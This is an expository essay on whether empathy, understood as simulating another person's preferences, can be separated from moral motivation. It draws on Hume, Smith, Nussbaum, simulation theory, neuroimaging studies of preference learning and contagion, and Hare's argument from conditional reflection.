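# Empathy as simulation of others' preferences, and whether it can be separated from moral motivation

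## What empathy and moral motivation mean, and four ways they might separate

Empathy is a loose term for the abilities that let one person know, and sometimes feel, what is going on in another's mind. A common method is simulation, in which a person imagines being in someone else's situation and uses her own reactions to judge what the other thinks or wants. To guess whether a friend will want to leave a party, for example, she imagines having the friend's headache and early train. Moral motivation is whatever moves a person to act rightly, which often means helping. In most people the two occur together so regularly that they can look like one thing. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether they are, and psychologists have run experiments on the question since the 1980s. If understanding what others want also makes a person wish them to have it, then improving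 that understanding improves conduct. Otherwise, a better understanding of people can help someone swindle them as well as help them.

### A nurse and a torturer

A nurse is changing the dressing on a man's burned hand. She knows that air hurts the raw skin, that pulling the gauze hurts most where it has stuck, and that waiting for the next pull is nearly as bad as the pull. So she soaks the gauze, tells him what is coming, and works fast. A torturer in her place would know all of this too, but he would leave the gauze dry, say nothing, and stop halfway so that the man would think it was over.

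Both have *cognitive empathy*, which means knowing what another person believes, wants or feels, whether by simulation or by any other route. Nothing in the story makes the torturer worse at this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* gives the example of inferring that a woman feels sad from her diagnosis of depression, which takes some medical knowledge and no imagination. In *Compassion*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2008) uses "empathy" for the ability to imagine another's situation. She notes that a sadist may have plenty of it and use it to do harm, and that an actor may have it for a character he refuses to pity. Some cruelty even depends on it. In Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, a guest argues that nobody can degrade or humiliate a victim without recognising the victim's humanity.

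The nurse may also wince. *Affect sharing* is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. In *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, Denham distinguishes it from mere knowledge by how it feels. Sharing another's pain is itself painful to some degree, while even a detailed conceptual grasp of that pain need not move anyone. The person sharing the feeling also has some awareness of whose feeling it is. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying lacks this awareness, so researchers call its response emotional contagion instead.

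A torturer may share his victim's feelings. In *The Bad Things We Do because of Empathy*, Breithaupt (2018) describes an empathic sadism in which an observer enjoys another's suffering, and he suggests that an abuser might heighten his own pleasure by sharing the intensity of what the victim feels. He calls this hypothetically possible and offers no data on actual offenders. Still, the possibility is reason enough to keep separate words for sharing a feeling and responding to it kindly.

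The nurse feels *empathic concern*, which the torturer lacks. It is a feeling for another in need that includes wanting that person to fare better. Many writers call it sympathy, or compassion when the misfortune is grave. It need not match what the other person feels. The patient, for example, is frightened and in pain, and the nurse is sorry for him. Nussbaum's analysis of compassion identifies the difference between nurse and torturer more exactly. On her account, a compassionate person thinks the suffering is serious, usually thinks the sufferer is not to blame for it, and counts the sufferer among her own important goals and projects. The torturer agrees that the pain is serious, which is why he chose it, and he may or may not blame the prisoner for it. But the prisoner's good is not among his goals. The central dispute is whether a fuller grasp of the pain could make it one. Nussbaum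 allows that a vivid presentation of a stranger's plight can, for a time, make the stranger central to what matters to the onlooker.

*Personal distress* is discomfort at another's suffering that moves one to end one's own discomfort. Denham's examples are throwing away a charity mailing that shows starving children and changing the channel when refugees appear. Too much of it can make a nurse leave the room or a torturer ask for earplugs. In ordinary life all these states mix. In an example from the Stanford entry, a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, be sorry for them, and be upset at having to attend, all within the same minute.

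*Altruistic motivation* is wanting another's good for that person's own sake. It can outlast the feelings that usually accompany it. Denham describes an overworked nurse with compassion fatigue who no longer shares her patients' feelings but keeps caring for them out of commitment, and whose ultimate goal is still their relief. Nor do the feelings guarantee an altruistic motive, since someone moved by another's plight might help only to feel better or to avoid guilt. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a long series of experiments to test this possibility.

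*Moral motivation* is being moved to act rightly. It may agree or conflict with altruistic motivation towards one person. Batson distinguishes the two because his research showed people giving a better job, or an earlier place for medical treatment, to someone they sympathised with, against their own principles of fairness. Much of what people count as morality also has little to do with anyone's welfare. Denham remarks, for example, that feeling for others will not make someone keep kosher. A torturer who believes that a confession will save a city may think he is doing his duty, and may even feel sorry for the prisoner.

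### Where the words came from

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), used "sympathy" to mean the human propensity to "receive by communication" other people's inclinations and sentiments. Pitson, in *Sympathy and Other Selves*, reads this as mostly a mechanism that carries mental states from one person to another, rather than a passion in its own right. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gave imagination the main role. Even when "our brother is upon the rack", he wrote, an onlooker at his ease cannot learn through his senses what the brother suffers and has to imagine what he himself would feel there. Smith also thought that even "the greatest ruffian" has some pity, so he would have expected some in the torturer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, the psychologist Edward Titchener coined the English word "empathy"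 in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". The German term belonged to aesthetics until the philosopher Theodor Lipps extended it to knowledge of other minds, which he attributed to an inner imitation of the facial expressions and gestures people see in one another. Max Scheler objected, in *The Nature of Sympathy* (1923), that the theory of empathy confused reproducing another's experience with having fellow-feeling for him. One must already know of another's pain to pity him, so pity cannot be how one learns of it.

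Psychologists took a long time to absorb Scheler's point. In 1969, Hogan defined empathy as an intellectual or imaginative grasp of another's state of mind, and Stotland defined it as any emotional reaction to another's emotion, which would include envy and delight at a rival's misfortune. Researchers began regularly dividing empathy into components only in the 1980s. *Empathy and the Danger of Inventing Words*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that the trouble began when the word was coined, because a new term needs to fill a gap in some reasonably stable way of talking, and the use of *Einfühlung* was never stable.

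### Settling the matter by definition

The word "empathy" is loose enough that an author can decide by definition whether it motivates, before looking at any evidence. In *The role of external factors in affect-sharing and their neural bases*, a review of brain research, Gamble, Henry and colleagues (2024) divide empathy into taking another's perspective, sharing the other's emotion, and empathic concern, which they define as the motivation to promote others' wellbeing. By that definition, a torturer with perfect insight has incomplete empathy, and "full empathy without caring" is a contradiction. Breithaupt defines empathy as co-experiencing another's situation and says he wants to disconnect it from morality. By his definition, the same torturer may have full empathy. Camassa (2019), in *“I Don’t Want Your Compassion!” The Importance of Empathy for Morality*, likewise treats empathy as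 a skill that is neutral in itself, like a surgeon's, which can be used to save a patient or to kill one.

The choice of definition can also bias how data are interpreted. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that empathy is a weak motive and that morality can do without it, relying partly on a study that found only a modest link between shared sadness and helping. Denham points out that the researchers coded concerned attention, such as a wrinkled brow, separately from shared sadness, and that Prinz counts only shared sadness as empathy. She says this comes close to assuming his conclusion. Denham openly stipulates a definition too, reserving "empathic concern" for concern that grows out of affect sharing and still includes it. By her definition, nobody can have empathic concern without affect sharing, although people can have other kinds of concern. The definition given with the nurse example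 does not build in that link, so it can be tested against evidence.

Camassa distinguishes six things that people mean by "empathy", from inferring someone's mental states to caring about the person. Camassa follows Batson's advice to recognise the different phenomena, choose labels and stick to them. Once the labels are fixed, "does empathy motivate?" splits into answerable questions, such as whether cognitive empathy alone ever produces altruistic motivation, or whether it does so only through affect sharing.

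### Four senses of "separable"

The claim that knowing what others feel can be separated from caring about it has two directions, knowing without caring and caring without knowing. In either direction, it can mean four different things.

Knowing and caring are separable *in concept* if one can describe either without the other and without contradicting oneself. The evidence comes from armchair reflection on definitions and on cases described in enough detail to reveal a hidden contradiction. The torturer's case seems to contain none. Anyone who disagrees has to find one, perhaps by arguing that a person who fully represents the prisoner's wish for the pain to stop already has that wish in some degree. In the other direction, Nussbaum thinks that people can be convinced that pigs and chickens suffer on factory farms, and feel compassion for them, without much attempt to imagine being a pig.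 Denham is less sure that such cases generalise. She closes with an unresolved doubt about whether concern for another person without any empathic engagement is fully intelligible, because seeing someone as a fellow subject may already involve sharing in his motivations. If she is right, the torturer too shares in his prisoner's motivations to some extent merely by seeing him as a person, though sharing a motive falls far short of acting on it.

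A description can be coherent even if nobody fits it. To show that knowing and caring separate in actual people, researchers have to find people who have one without the other, so they study offenders, patients and small children. Psychopaths are the usual candidates for knowing without caring, since most of them read other minds about as well as anyone. For caring without knowing, Denham reports an argument by the philosopher Shaun Nichols that children help others at twelve to eighteen months, long before they can work out that someone holds a false belief.

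In each such case, the person must really have the ability and must lack the motive altogether. A torturer who pities his prisoner but fears his commander more is not an example, because his motive is only outweighed. Timing also matters, since the exhausted nurse who shares no feelings tonight might never have come to care for patients if she had shared none at the age of three. Denham uses cases like the nurse's to reject the claim that empathy must be present whenever concern for others moves someone to act, but leaves open whether people need empathy to develop the capacity to be moved by such concern.

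Even if researchers found a clear case of knowing without caring, the two might still depend on each other in everyone else. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, even though some lifelong smokers have healthy lungs. Knowing and caring are separable *in cause* if changing one leaves the other unchanged, so the evidence has to come from interventions. Gamble and colleagues cite experiments in which a placebo painkiller reduced people's own pain and their empathy for another's pain, and as a further result they helped less. This is evidence against separating affect sharing from helping, but it doesn't show what changing cognitive empathy alone would do. Comparisons between groups are weaker evidence. If psychopaths lack both affect sharing and moral motivation, one lack may have caused the other, or something else may have caused both. The philosopher Heidi Maibom, whom Denham cites, suggests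 a general lack of fear as the common cause; Camassa, following Prinz, suggests that psychopaths feel no emotion very deeply.

Empathy and moral motivation are separable *by design* if someone can build a system that has one without the other. A working example would settle the question if its builders could show that it models people well and has no coupling. A *coupling* is any link by which another's represented state changes what the agent itself pursues. An agent without coupling may still use what it knows about people to choose its means, as a torturer does who only wants a confession. A torturer who wants the pain itself does have a coupling, but a reversed one, since he seeks the victim's suffering instead of trying to relieve it.

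Causal independence in adults does not show that anyone could build such a thing from scratch. Adult concern may have needed affect sharing to develop even if it no longer depends on it, just as an arch needs a wooden frame during construction but stands without one afterwards. Nor would a machine reveal much about human beings, since it might work differently. But a single real case, human or artificial, would prove separability in the first sense, that the description is coherent.

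How the machine gets its knowledge also matters. A program that learned people's preferences from sales records would have cognitive empathy as defined here, and it would not be surprising if it didn't care about those people. Empathy is harder to separate from motivation in an agent that works out what hurts someone else by applying its own aversion to pain to their situation, because that aversion already motivates the agent.

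## How one mind simulates another's preferences

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman argued that people commonly rely on simulation to find out what others want, a view called simulation theory. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* breaks the process into steps. For example, Anna might want to predict whether her friend Ben, the party guest with the headache and the early train, will leave. She first pretends to have his desires and beliefs, imagining that she wants her head to stop throbbing and believes the alarm will go off at five. She feeds these pretend states into the decision-making process she uses for herself, which produces a pretend decision to go home. She then attributes this decision to Ben and predicts that he will leave. Anna herself stays at the party because her decision process ran *offline*, meaning that it used pretend inputs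 and its output did not guide her own actions.

Goldman distinguishes supposing that something is so, which is purely intellectual, from trying to produce in oneself a state like the one imagined, as people do when they visualise a face. He thinks the pretending involved in simulation must be of the second kind. Anna tries to bring on something like wanting to leave, rather than just entertaining the thought that Ben wants to. The theory matters for moral motivation because it implies that the simulator has a state resembling a desire, and her desires normally lead to action.

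### Theory-theory and empathy without simulation

According to the main rival, theory-theory, Anna infers what Ben will do from general beliefs about how minds work, for instance that people who are in pain and expect an early start tend to cut their evenings short. This requires her to know a good deal of psychology, even if she could not put it into words, whereas simulating Ben requires only a mind that works like his. If theory-theory were the whole truth, predicting what people want would be much like predicting when a kettle will boil, and there would be little reason to expect the prediction itself to move anyone.

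The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is a form of theorizing. If Anna imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what comes to mind depends on how much physics she knows, so imagining being Ben should depend just as much on how much psychology she knows. Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, make decisions. If Anna's decision process resembles Ben's and she starts it from similar inputs, its output will resemble his even if she knows no psychology. This reply works to the extent that the two minds are alike. Where they differ, Anna has to correct the result, perhaps by remembering that Ben hates to be the first to go. Goldman accepts this and favours an account that combines simulation and theory, and some theory-theorists have come to accept that people do certain tasks by simulation.

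Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. On the standard account, Anna notices what her pretend decision was, classifies it, and infers that Ben's will be the same. Gordon distrusts both the introspection and the inference "from me to you". He thinks that in her imagination the word "I" comes to refer to Ben, much as an actor becomes a character, so she has nothing left to transfer. *Simulation Theory* objects that Anna does not turn into Ben, and that she believes nothing about him until she ascribes the decision to him. Heal holds that thinking about someone's thoughts involves thinking thoughts with the same content, which she calls co-cognition, and that we can know this without experiments. The dispute with Gordon matters for motivation. On the standard account, Anna labels the pretend desire as Ben's, and that label could stop her from acting on it. If she only has an imagined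 "I" who wants to go home, something else must stop her from going.

There is little evidence that could decide between simulation and theory. Some of the best comes from brain-damaged patients who have lost much of their capacity to feel fear, disgust or anger. They also have trouble recognising that emotion in other people's facial expressions, although they still understand what it is. Simulation theory explains this easily, since on that view people use their own capacity to feel an emotion to recognise it in others. But recognising disgust is a very different task from working out whether somebody would rather have £10 today or £20 next month.

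Ratcliffe, in *Empathy without Simulation*, rejects the idea that empathy consists in reproducing another's experience. He starts from what therapists and doctors say about their work, because they often have to understand experiences unlike any of their own. On his account, a therapist suspends her assumption that the patient's world is like hers, then explores it with him, asking questions and revising her understanding. Realising that he is unlike her in some respect can count as empathy, though she has replicated nothing. Simulation may help her, but Ratcliffe thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy. He draws on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who says that a therapist can put into words things the client is scarcely aware of. Rogers also describes sensing a client's anger "as if" it were his own, which sounds like simulation, but an exact copy of the client's experience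 would not give the therapist that insight.

Ratcliffe's argument is about understanding a person's life over many conversations, and it is compatible with simulation in quick guesses about who will leave a party. But if people can grasp what someone else wants without reproducing the desire in themselves, they have no reproduced desire that could influence their own conduct. Some simulation theorists, however, include caring in their definition of empathy. Ratcliffe reports that de Vignemont and Jacob do so to exclude someone who replicates another's grief and then laughs at it.

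### Keeping two sets of desires apart

Someone who simulates another person's preferences has two sets of desires, her own and the pretend ones. *Quarantine* means keeping her own desires out of the simulation and the pretend desires out of her own decisions. If Anna is enjoying the band and therefore guesses that Ben will stay for another hour, she is predicting what she would like instead of what Ben would like. Quarantine also fails if she pictures his headache so well that she goes to fetch her own coat, because she is then acting on a desire that isn't hers.

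A well-known example from psychology shows how a person's own state can distort a simulation. People who own a coffee mug ask considerably more money for it than people without one think it is worth, a finding called the endowment effect. People who do not yet have a mug underestimate the price they will ask once they own it. In 1995 the philosophers Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alan Leslie used this against simulation theory. They argued that a simulation should get the price right, because the predictor and the future owner are the same person with the same decision process, and the situation is too simple to imagine wrongly. But research by George Loewenstein and others has found many cases in which people's present state limits what they can imagine, even about their own future, and people without a mug apparently cannot fully imagine owning one.

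If Anna's own preferences influence her simulation of Ben's, she will predict his preferences badly, and she can discover the error when her prediction fails. It is harder for her to notice when the preferences she simulates for Ben influence her own, because nobody will tell her that her wish to go home came from him.

### Learning what another person will choose

Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others’ Decisions*, tested whether people learn about another's values with the same process they use for their own. They scanned 39 volunteers and analysed data from 36. In one task, the volunteers played for themselves, choosing between two patterns on a screen. Each pattern was marked with the points it would earn if it won, and the volunteers had to learn from experience which won more often. In the other task, they watched another player and predicted each choice.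 A correct prediction earned a fixed reward, whatever the player won. The volunteers believed that the player was an earlier participant, but a computer model made the choices.

The volunteers kept their own preferences out of their predictions fairly well. When they played for themselves, 23 of the 36 avoided risk, and the group chose the more likely pattern more often than a player indifferent to risk would have. The computer player was indifferent to risk, and only three volunteers predicted its choices as if it shared their caution. A further experiment with 22 people added a cautious player, and the predictions shifted to match its caution.

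To explain how the volunteers learned, Suzuki and colleagues used *prediction errors*, which are the gaps between what a learner expects and what happens. The following numbers are invented, but the steps are those of their model. A volunteer estimates that, in the player's eyes, pattern A has a 0.60 chance of winning. On this trial A would pay 40 points and B would pay 50. To the player, then, A is worth 0.60 × 40 = 24 and B is worth 0.40 × 50 = 20, so the volunteer expects the player to choose A, say with probability 0.69. The player does choose A, and A wins. The simulated reward error is the outcome minus the estimated chance of winning, or 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The simulated action error is the choice minus its predicted probability, or 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The model multiplies each error by a learning rate, here 0.2 for rewards and 0.1 for actions, and adds the results to the old estimate:

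new estimate = 0.60 + (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.1 × 0.31) = 0.711

(The published model also rescales the action error before adding it, which this example omits.) If A had lost, the reward error would have been 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, and the new estimate would have been 0.60 − 0.12 + 0.031 = 0.511. The player's choice would still have raised the estimate by 0.031, because someone who picks A presumably values it.

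The reward part of this rule has the same form as the rule that fitted the volunteers' learning about their own prizes. The full model predicted 93 per cent of their choices and fitted better than versions with only one of the errors. In the scanner, the simulated reward error correlated with activity in a single region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. The same region responded to the volunteers' own reward errors when they played for themselves, as simulation theory predicts. The action error correlated with activity higher up and towards the side. A strict simulation theory would not require this error, because a learner who only ran her own valuation process would need to see only the player's prizes. People seem to simulate the other person and then correct the simulation by watching what that person does, so Ratcliffe's attention to difference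 has a role even in a gambling game.

Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region closely involved in reward, followed reward errors only when the volunteers played for themselves. The volunteers had no stake in the player's winnings, and Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the striatum may respond to another person's outcomes only when those outcomes are more personal to the observer. So the volunteers could model the player's gains very accurately without any sign in that region that the gains mattered to them.

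Later work supports the finding about the ventromedial region. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* (2015) examined patients with injuries there. Their impairment is evidence that the region contributes to such learning, which a scan alone cannot establish. The 2026 review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which the region registered reward errors whether the reward went to oneself or to another.

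### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Suzuki's volunteers only had to predict, but Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, studied what happens when people act on preferences that are not their own. They used choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Researchers describe a person's impatience by a discount rate, k, and commonly calculate the present value of a sum M that arrives after D days as M / (1 + kD). Someone with a k of 0.01 values £20 in thirty days at about £15.40 today, so she will turn down £10 now and wait. Someone with a k of 0.1 values it at £5, so he will take the £10.

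The experimenters screened 87 people, picked the ten most patient and the ten least patient, and paired each patient person with an impatient one. Partners learned each other's preferences by trial and error, and then met. In the scanner, each participant chose for herself in some blocks of trials and for her partner in others. At the end, the experimenters paid out one choice of each kind to the person it concerned. The analysis covered 19 people, because one never learned to reproduce the partner's choices.

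When participants chose for themselves, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed their own preferences. Activity in a region above it, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, followed the partner's preferences, although these had no bearing on the task. When participants chose for the partner, ventromedial activity followed the partner's preferences and dorsomedial activity followed the participant's own. Nicolle and colleagues measured activity at five points from the bottom to the top of this strip of cortex and found a strong gradient between preferences that people acted on and preferences that they only modelled (t = 6.28), but none between self and other (t = −1.06).

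If the result is right, the brain separates preferences that guide action from preferences that are only being considered, as quarantine requires. But the separation does not depend on whose preferences they are. A participant's own impatience was represented in the upper region once she was choosing for someone else. Her partner's preferences guided her choices when the experimenter told her to choose for her partner. Understanding them was not enough, since she understood them just as well in the blocks where she chose for herself.

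The role of the upper, dorsomedial region is less certain than the lower one's. Nicolle and colleagues acknowledge that, during choices for the partner, its activity may have reflected how much participants thought their own values would influence the partner. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues, 2019) examined choices about delay and risk, and concluded that the region computes value for both self and other. This supports Nicolle and colleagues' view that the brain does not simply use one region for self and another for other, but it fits less well with the idea that the dorsomedial region handles only choices nobody is making.

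### Tastes that rub off

Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, tested whether learning another person's preferences changes one's own. Twenty-seven volunteers made 100 choices between sooner and later sums for themselves. They then chose for a partner, with feedback after each choice, until they were right 85 per cent of the time or had made 60 choices. After that, they alternated between ten choices for themselves and ten for the partner. They thought the partner was playing in the next room, but it was a computer simulation with a discount rate that the experimenters had set well above or below the volunteer's own.

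Garvert and colleagues expressed any change as a fraction of the original distance between the two, with all rates on a logarithmic scale:

shift = (own rate afterwards − own rate before) / (partner's rate − own rate before)

A volunteer who started at −2.0, took the partner to be at −1.0 and ended at −1.8 would have a shift of 0.2. On average, the volunteers moved towards the partner (t = 3.06, p = 0.006). Their estimates of the partner showed no bias towards themselves, so quarantine failed in only one direction. This may be because feedback corrected every wrong prediction, whereas nothing corrected a change in the volunteers' own choices.

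In one further experiment, people's preferences also shifted when the experimenters told them they were choosing for a computer, so a wish to fit in with another person is not the whole explanation. In another, their preferences did not shift when they saw the same stimuli and made the same responses but had to learn where a dot lay relative to an invisible line, which requires no thought about how much anyone dislikes waiting. The shift apparently required people to evaluate the options, not just repeat the responses.

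A second experiment scanned 27 people and used the fact that brain activity tends to weaken when the same population of cells responds twice in a row. In the medial prefrontal cortex, valuing an offer for oneself and then for the new partner produced more of this weakening as learning went on, which suggests that the two valuations had come to share more cells. People in whom the overlap grew most also shifted their own preferences most (r = 0.54). Preferences also shifted more in people whose striatum responded more strongly when the partner made a choice they would not have made (r = 0.50). These brain results should be treated with some caution because the samples were small and the striatal response itself did not survive correction for the number of brain locations tested.

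The behavioural shift has held up better towards patient partners than towards impulsive ones. Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, repeated the experiment with samples of 48 and 98 non-autistic adults. Garvert co-wrote the paper, so the replication is not fully independent. People moved clearly towards partners more patient than themselves, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.37 standard deviations. The effects were 0.31 and 0.13 for more impulsive partners, and the smaller of these was indistinguishable from zero. Some of this asymmetry could come from people growing more patient over a long session. That can't easily explain all of it, since growing more patient would have moved people away from impulsive partners, and both samples moved slightly towards them on average.

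Newer studies extend the effect to other preferences. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026), 40 people who watched others gamble shifted their own preferences towards those of both cautious and daring choosers, with effects of 0.99 and 0.69. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (2025) compared 33 patients who had medial prefrontal damage with 17 who had damage elsewhere and 71 people who had none. Damage to the upper and lower parts of the region had different effects on social influence and on discounting, so the region probably helps cause the shift.

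The shift may not be a leak. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, propose that people are often unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's as evidence. Anna may not know how much she minds waiting for money, and on learning that Ben doesn't mind, she may conclude that waiting is not so bad. On this reading, she shifted because she drew a conclusion from what she learned about Ben, not because quarantine failed. The theory predicts that people whose own choices are more erratic will shift more. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (2021) uses the same uncertainty to explain why susceptibility to peers changes over adolescence. The theory might also explain the influence of patient partners, if people suspect that patience is wiser.

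Other results suggest that simulating someone's preferences can change one's own directly, without one treating them as evidence about what one would like. In the larger sample of Thomas and colleagues, only 40 per cent of those asked had believed that the partners were real. A computer's preferences would be odd evidence about one's own, yet disbelief made no detectable difference to the shift in participants' preferences. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025) found that merely imagining a pleasant experience produces prediction errors and alters people's real preferences, even though it involves nobody else's tastes. People probably do some of both. In either case, representing what another person wants can change what one wants oneself, and people may not notice the change. In Thomas and colleagues' larger sample, 43 per cent of those asked had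 not noticed their choices changing.

### What a simulated desire can and cannot do

A simulated desire doesn't motivate action as long as it is quarantined, or kept separate from the simulator's own desires. Anna can model Ben's wish to go home and then either call him a taxi or hide his coat, and the simulation is the same in both cases. Unless fully representing a preference already means acquiring it, as the philosopher R. M. Hare claimed, something else must connect what Anna knows about Ben to how she treats him. In these experiments, the experimenters supplied that connection by paying participants for good predictions or instructing them to choose for a partner.

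The shift that Garvert found is a coupling, since the partner's preferences changed what the volunteers pursued for themselves. A volunteer with a patient partner became more willing to wait for her own money, which is different from wanting her partner to have money. When two people want something that only one can have, this kind of coupling even makes them rivals. If Anna imagines Ben's desire for the last slice of cake and starts to feel it herself, she will want the slice for herself.

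Simulating another person's preferences can change one's own, and this can contribute more to morality when those preferences are about how to treat people. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (2025) reports that people who learned an anonymous teacher's preferences about punishing unfair divisions of money began to punish more like the teacher. They had adopted a standard of fairness, but whether it improved them morally depended on the teacher, and it gave them no particular concern for the teacher's welfare.

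In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, Nichols therefore looks for the motive in a separate part of the mind, which he calls the Concern Mechanism. It needs very little information about other minds, perhaps only that someone is in distress. That would explain how very young children can help, such as the twelve-month-old girl in one of his cases who fetched a cup for a crying friend. Still, some awareness of another mind seems necessary. Nichols imagines aliens who find human crying unpleasant but do not think humans have minds. They might help to stop the noise, and it would be hard to call that altruism. If he is right, simulation mainly makes help more accurate. Anna can use it to work out that Ben wants a quiet taxi and no company, but she has to want to help him already.

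## Whether fully representing a preference means acquiring it

Unlike Nichols, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare claimed in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that nobody can fully know what another person wants, and how badly, without acquiring an equally strong preference. If Hare was right, the torturer who is said to know all that the nurse knows and not care either fails to grasp how much his prisoner wants the pain to stop or has acquired a wish for it to stop. But the wish Hare had in mind is about what should happen to the torturer himself if he were in the prisoner's place, with the prisoner's body, character and desires.

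### Hare's argument

Hare started from two claims about moral judgements. The first is that they prescribe action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something has an overriding desire to do it, and intends to do it if she thinks she can. The second is that moral judgements are universal, so a judgement about one case covers every case with the same general features, whoever is in which position. In an early example, a man is owed money by one person and owes money to another, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If he simply decides to have his debtor locked up, there may be no argument against him. If he claims that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which his own creditor should lock him up too, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare thought the argument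 would still work if the man had no debts, because the principle would also cover the imaginary case in which he did.

Hare needed a third premise to explain why the man should care about an imaginary case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this premise *conditional reflection*. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, says roughly that someone who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case, in the same direction and equally strong. Hare approved of Gibbard's reading, writing that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*).

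Hare considered conditional reflection a conceptual truth, and he traced it to the word "I". In his view, calling someone in an imagined case "I" both picks him out and expresses concern that he should get what he wants. Suppose Anna imagines changing places right now with a man who is being maltreated, and having his dislike of it. If she really thinks of the man in that position as herself, Hare said, she will be as averse to the treatment as he is.

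Rabinowicz works through a small example. A lecturer has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, but they haven't fixed a time. The secretary phones him at home to say that they are waiting. It is a beautiful day and he would much rather cycle in than drive, while the students want him there as soon as possible. His preference for cycling has a strength of +4, John's preference against it has a strength of −3, and Mary's has a strength of −2. (Hare more or less took it for granted that one can measure different people's preferences on a single scale.)

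The lecturer first imagines being John, with John's dislike of waiting, and sees that he would then have a preference of −3. By conditional reflection, he now has a preference of −3 about that case. He does the same for Mary and acquires a preference of −2. Since all three preferences are now his, Hare thought, he can settle the matter as he would settle a conflict between two wishes of his own, by adding them up:

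4 − 3 − 2 = −1

So he takes the car. Preference utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, also implies that he should. The lecturer needed only imagination, the facts and a willingness to ask what he ought to do, even though he started with no sympathy for the students.

### Knowing what one would want without wanting it

Rabinowicz knows that if he had a sadistic disposition, he would wish to cause pain. Knowing this doesn't make him wish now that he should get to cause pain if he were a sadist. Similarly, in a more ordinary case, Anna knows that after six drinks she would want to drive home, but she now wants somebody to take her keys if she drinks that much.

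Part of Hare's reply is that someone can acquire a preference without letting it override all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Napoleon, who wanted victory at Waterloo. If thinking "suppose I were Napoleon" committed people to everything he wanted, nobody could consistently prescribe that men like Napoleon should lose. Hare needed the weaker claim that Napoleon's wish gets some weight, in proportion to its strength, alongside the wishes of everyone else the battle affects. A sadist's wish would likewise count, though his victim's would usually outweigh it. But someone who rejects the sadist's wish as corrupt gives it no weight at all, even though she seems to know perfectly well what the wish is.

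Hare also borrowed an idea from the philosopher Richard Brandt, that rational people go by the preferences they would still have after full exposure to logic and the facts. Anna might lose her drunken wish to drive if she saw the risks clearly, but a sadist might still want to hurt people, since he may already know exactly how much he hurts them and like it. Even where the idea works, the preference someone would have if she were better informed is not the one she has, so a person who acquires it has not acquired her actual preference. Daskal, who also worries about combining Brandt's idea with conditional reflection, accepts this consequence in some cases. If a woman's upbringing has taught her to undervalue herself, he thinks others may have to give her interests more weight than she does.

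Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle and perhaps treating it as a requirement of rationality, which ideally self-confident and well-integrated people would meet. He then sets the worry aside, because two students' dislike of waiting is not corrupt. That is enough for his purposes, but it gives up the claim that fully representing a preference means acquiring it. If conditional reflection is only a requirement of rationality, a person can fully know what another wants and still, irrationally, fail to acquire the preference.

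Even the charge of irrationality is hard to prove. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that people who violate a similar principle for beliefs will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, provided they think the hypothetical case has some chance of occurring. Rabinowicz once hoped for a similar proof about preferences. Such a proof doesn't work for Hare's cases, because the lecturer has zero chance of ever being exactly in John's position, with all of John's characteristics.

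The best support for Hare comes from suffering. He distinguished pain, which a person may not mind, from suffering, which includes wanting it to end. Somebody who imagines another's suffering without the wanting has left out part of it. Hare extended this to preferences in general, and wrote that people who don't feel a preference as intensely as its owner have not fully represented his situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many preferences involve no feeling. John may prefer punctual lecturers for years without ever feeling the preference, and he shows it by whose courses he takes. There is no feeling to reproduce here, and a person who knows which courses he will choose, and what he would give up for them, seems to know everything about the preference.

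### A preference about a case that will never arise

Suppose that conditional reflection is true without exception. The lecturer now has a preference against cycling in the case where he is John. The philosophers G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) pointed out that this preference doesn't conflict with his preference for cycling in the case where he is himself. If he wants to cycle and to stay dry, rain will frustrate one of those wishes because both are about this morning's journey. But cycling this morning frustrates nothing he wants for the imaginary morning on which he is John. Rabinowicz calls this the no-conflict problem.

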